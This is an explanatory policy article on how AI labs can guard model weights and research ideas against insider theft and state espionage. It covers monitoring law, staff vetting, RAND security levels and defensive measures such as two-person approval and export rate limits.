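Google's Facade missed most of the volunteers who tested it, and it was not designed to catch people who take their own work. Model weights should be easier to watch than documents, because the files are enormous and few people need to copy a whole set. A simple rule that flags every bulk copy of the weights could work well without modelling normal behaviour.

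Just Security recommends that labs also log what employees ask internal AI models and what the models answer. These models can produce sensitive information on demand, which a log of opened files would miss. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, warn that coding assistants with broad access may show restricted material to people not authorised to see it. People also ask AI models about their health and their disputes with managers, so a lab that keeps these logs should tightly limit who can read them.

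### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie-detector test. An exemption allows an employer to request a polygraph test during an investigation into a specific loss, such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employee had access to the property and the employer has reasonable suspicion. The employer must explain the grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand. The employee can refuse, and the employer cannot dismiss them for refusing or failing the test without other evidence.

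Routine polygraph screening of lab staff is therefore illegal. Given how many loyal people would fail, labs are not missing much.

### Europe

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring employees and must show that the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Regulators rarely accept employees' consent as that basis, because few employees feel free to refuse. The employer must usually complete a written assessment of the effects of systematic monitoring before starting it.

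In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. It told national courts to ask whether the employer gave advance notice and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, where there is one, to use software that can monitor employees. The EU's AI Act bans most workplace systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data. British privacy rules are close to the EU's, so a lab with offices in San Francisco, London and Paris will probably need different versions of its monitoring programme.

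### What changes with classified work

A lab cannot put its staff through the clearance system on its own. A person needs a government sponsor and a job that requires classified information, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *The Personnel Vetting Process*. Once cleared, employees come under the government's continuous vetting and its reporting rules.

Federal rules for contractors also require the company to run an insider-risk programme, train its cleared staff and report information that raises doubts about them. The polygraph act lets the government test contractors' employees in some defence and intelligence work, but it does not give the company that power.

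These rules apply only to the people and systems involved in the classified work. Clearances normally go to US citizens, so many of a lab's researchers could not get one. A Pentagon contract does not by itself make the weights of a company's commercial model classified, and the lab would still have to protect them under ordinary employment law.

### What labs say they do

The labs' public statements describe controls on data more than checks on people. In October 2023 OpenAI said it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" for its unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted staff access to sensitive projects, added fingerprint checks and blocked outside connections by default.

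Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it tightened security for its Claude Opus 4 model. It listed more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. But under its policy at the time, this standard was not meant to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for example by compromising an insider, which would include recruiting an employee.

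Other companies have promised less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers commit to protecting weights against insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. It found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful spy would leave no public record and a company that discovered one might not disclose it. None of these statements gives the number of alerts a lab investigates or how many turn out to be innocent.

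### What outside bodies advise

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. It advised labs to immediately reduce how many people can access weights, set up insider-risk programmes and hire outsiders to test their defences. The report also introduced five security levels, each meant to withstand a stronger attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, have since extended the levels to cover research ideas, such as a better way of training a model. The table lists some of the staff measures they add at each level.

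| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Security training, exit procedures, whistleblower protection |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual computer use |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Reporting of risky relationships, travel approval, two-person access, compulsory holidays |
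| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work, possibly on-site housing |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what each level of protection would require and leave labs to decide whether it is worthwhile. They expect level 3 to be noticeable in daily work and levels 4 and 5 to change how a lab operates. Nobody has tested whether the staff measures catch spies. The ratings come from expert judgement, and only three of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in attacks that use human sources.

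Some of them would also be hard to carry out lawfully. Level 5 would keep foreign nationals away from the most sensitive ideas, which a private employer could seldom do unless the government required it. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has similar problems. All staff, even those with only basic access, would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's long clearance form, which seems unnecessary for canteen workers. People with the highest access would accept restrictions after they leave, but California voids most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. The draft lists monitoring under California law and screening of non-US citizens as open questions.

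### Help from the government

The FBI briefs companies on how foreign services approach employees, and its field offices have staff who deal with the private sector. A lab can learn from a briefing which conferences, job offers or go-betweens to be wary of, but much of what the government knows is classified. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Security Priorities* that agencies prepare unclassified accounts of how states target lab staff, which employees without clearances could read.

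In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, but the memorandum does not specify which employees this would cover, what officials would check or how a person could challenge the result.

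Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence information and give the lab only a recommendation about access. Congress could also override parts of California's law on investigative reports for a few sensitive jobs. Gekker and colleagues suggest either extending clearances to some AI researchers or borrowing particular checks, such as one for links to foreign intelligence. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, arguing that the security of the leading labs is a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

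### Should labs screen their staff more?

Supporters of more screening say that labs face the same enemies as defence contractors but know much less about their own employees. Thiergart and colleagues plan for state operations with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and budgets of up to $1 billion. An ordinary background check covers criminal records and past jobs, but Gekker and colleagues point out that it will not find a secret relationship with an intelligence officer or debts that make someone easy to blackmail. War on the Rocks (2025) compares the labs to private nuclear facilities, and few people would want a nuclear site to hire based only on a CV and a criminal records check.

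Some screening also works without predicting anyone's loyalty. North Korean workers have used stolen identities to get remote jobs at American companies. A lab can stop many of them by checking documents carefully and meeting new employees in person.

Vetting might even protect foreign staff. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, and its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Just Security argues that careful vetting of individuals would let labs keep employing foreign researchers and would be far better than a general ban. Researchers who dislike vetting might still prefer it to suddenly losing access.

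Opponents can reply that the system labs would be copying has a poor record of finding spies. Ames and several others passed official checks while they were spying, and a check at hiring would have come too early to catch most of the spies in Project Slammer. Copying the system would also do harm right away. Researchers with family in China could take jobs elsewhere, and China is recruiting them. Those who stayed might no longer tell the company about pressure on their relatives, which is the information it most needs.

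Bias is likely even if nobody intends it, because people with family abroad have more to declare. Mistakes would be hard to correct if a recommendation came without reasons, since an engineer who never learns why she lost her access cannot clear up a misunderstanding like the one over Brian Kelley's jogging map.

A lab's files on its employees would also be a target for theft. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, a theft that officials linked to China. If a lab recorded all its employees' debts, affairs and foreign relatives, anyone who stole those records would have a list of people to approach and ways to pressure them.

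The case for vetting is much stronger for the few people who can copy the weights or switch off the monitoring than for the whole company. They could do more damage, fewer innocent people are vetted, and the lab has the resources to vet each person carefully. Even for them, vetting should be only one precaution among several. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked government-style checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and did not place them among the ten most important measures.

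### Measures that need no suspect

A lab can make theft harder without deciding who might be a spy, most simply by giving fewer people access. If 50 people can reach the weights instead of 500, a foreign service has fewer useful people to approach and the lab has fewer to check. Researchers can often work by sending requests to a model, without being able to copy the weights. The lab should also remove access when someone changes jobs, which would eliminate many permissions people no longer need.

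Two-person approval prevents anyone from exporting weights or changing their protection alone, so a recruited employee must recruit or deceive a colleague. Deception may be easy if the second person approves every request from a friend, so the approver should come from another team and see exactly what will be copied and where it will go. Compulsory holidays also bring in a second person, who may notice something the usual employee has been hiding.

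Export limits can slow theft because model weights are large. A one-terabyte set of weights, or 8 trillion bits, could leave over a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 1 million bits a second, the same transfer would take about 93 days, which gives the lab far more time to notice. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit that holds even if an attacker controls the software, but they have not settled on a figure. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which they concede could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

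A limit on data does little to protect ideas, since an employee can explain a new training method in a half-hour call. To protect ideas, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on dividing up knowledge so that no one person has all of it. This hinders research, because researchers often make progress by combining results from different projects. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a few unusually valuable methods, but probably not for everything a lab discovers.

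Finally, employees need someone they trust to report to when a stranger offers money for "consulting" or an official in their home country starts asking about their work. The first request may be harmless, and an employee who reports it at that point has no wrongdoing to admit. Reports should not go to the employee's manager or whoever handles their visa, and the lab should promise that an honest report will not count against the employee. The lab should also explain when it will pass a report to the FBI, since an employee with parents abroad may fear what happens next. Safety complaints should go through a separate channel, so that employees who report a dangerous model never feel they are reporting to counterintelligence.
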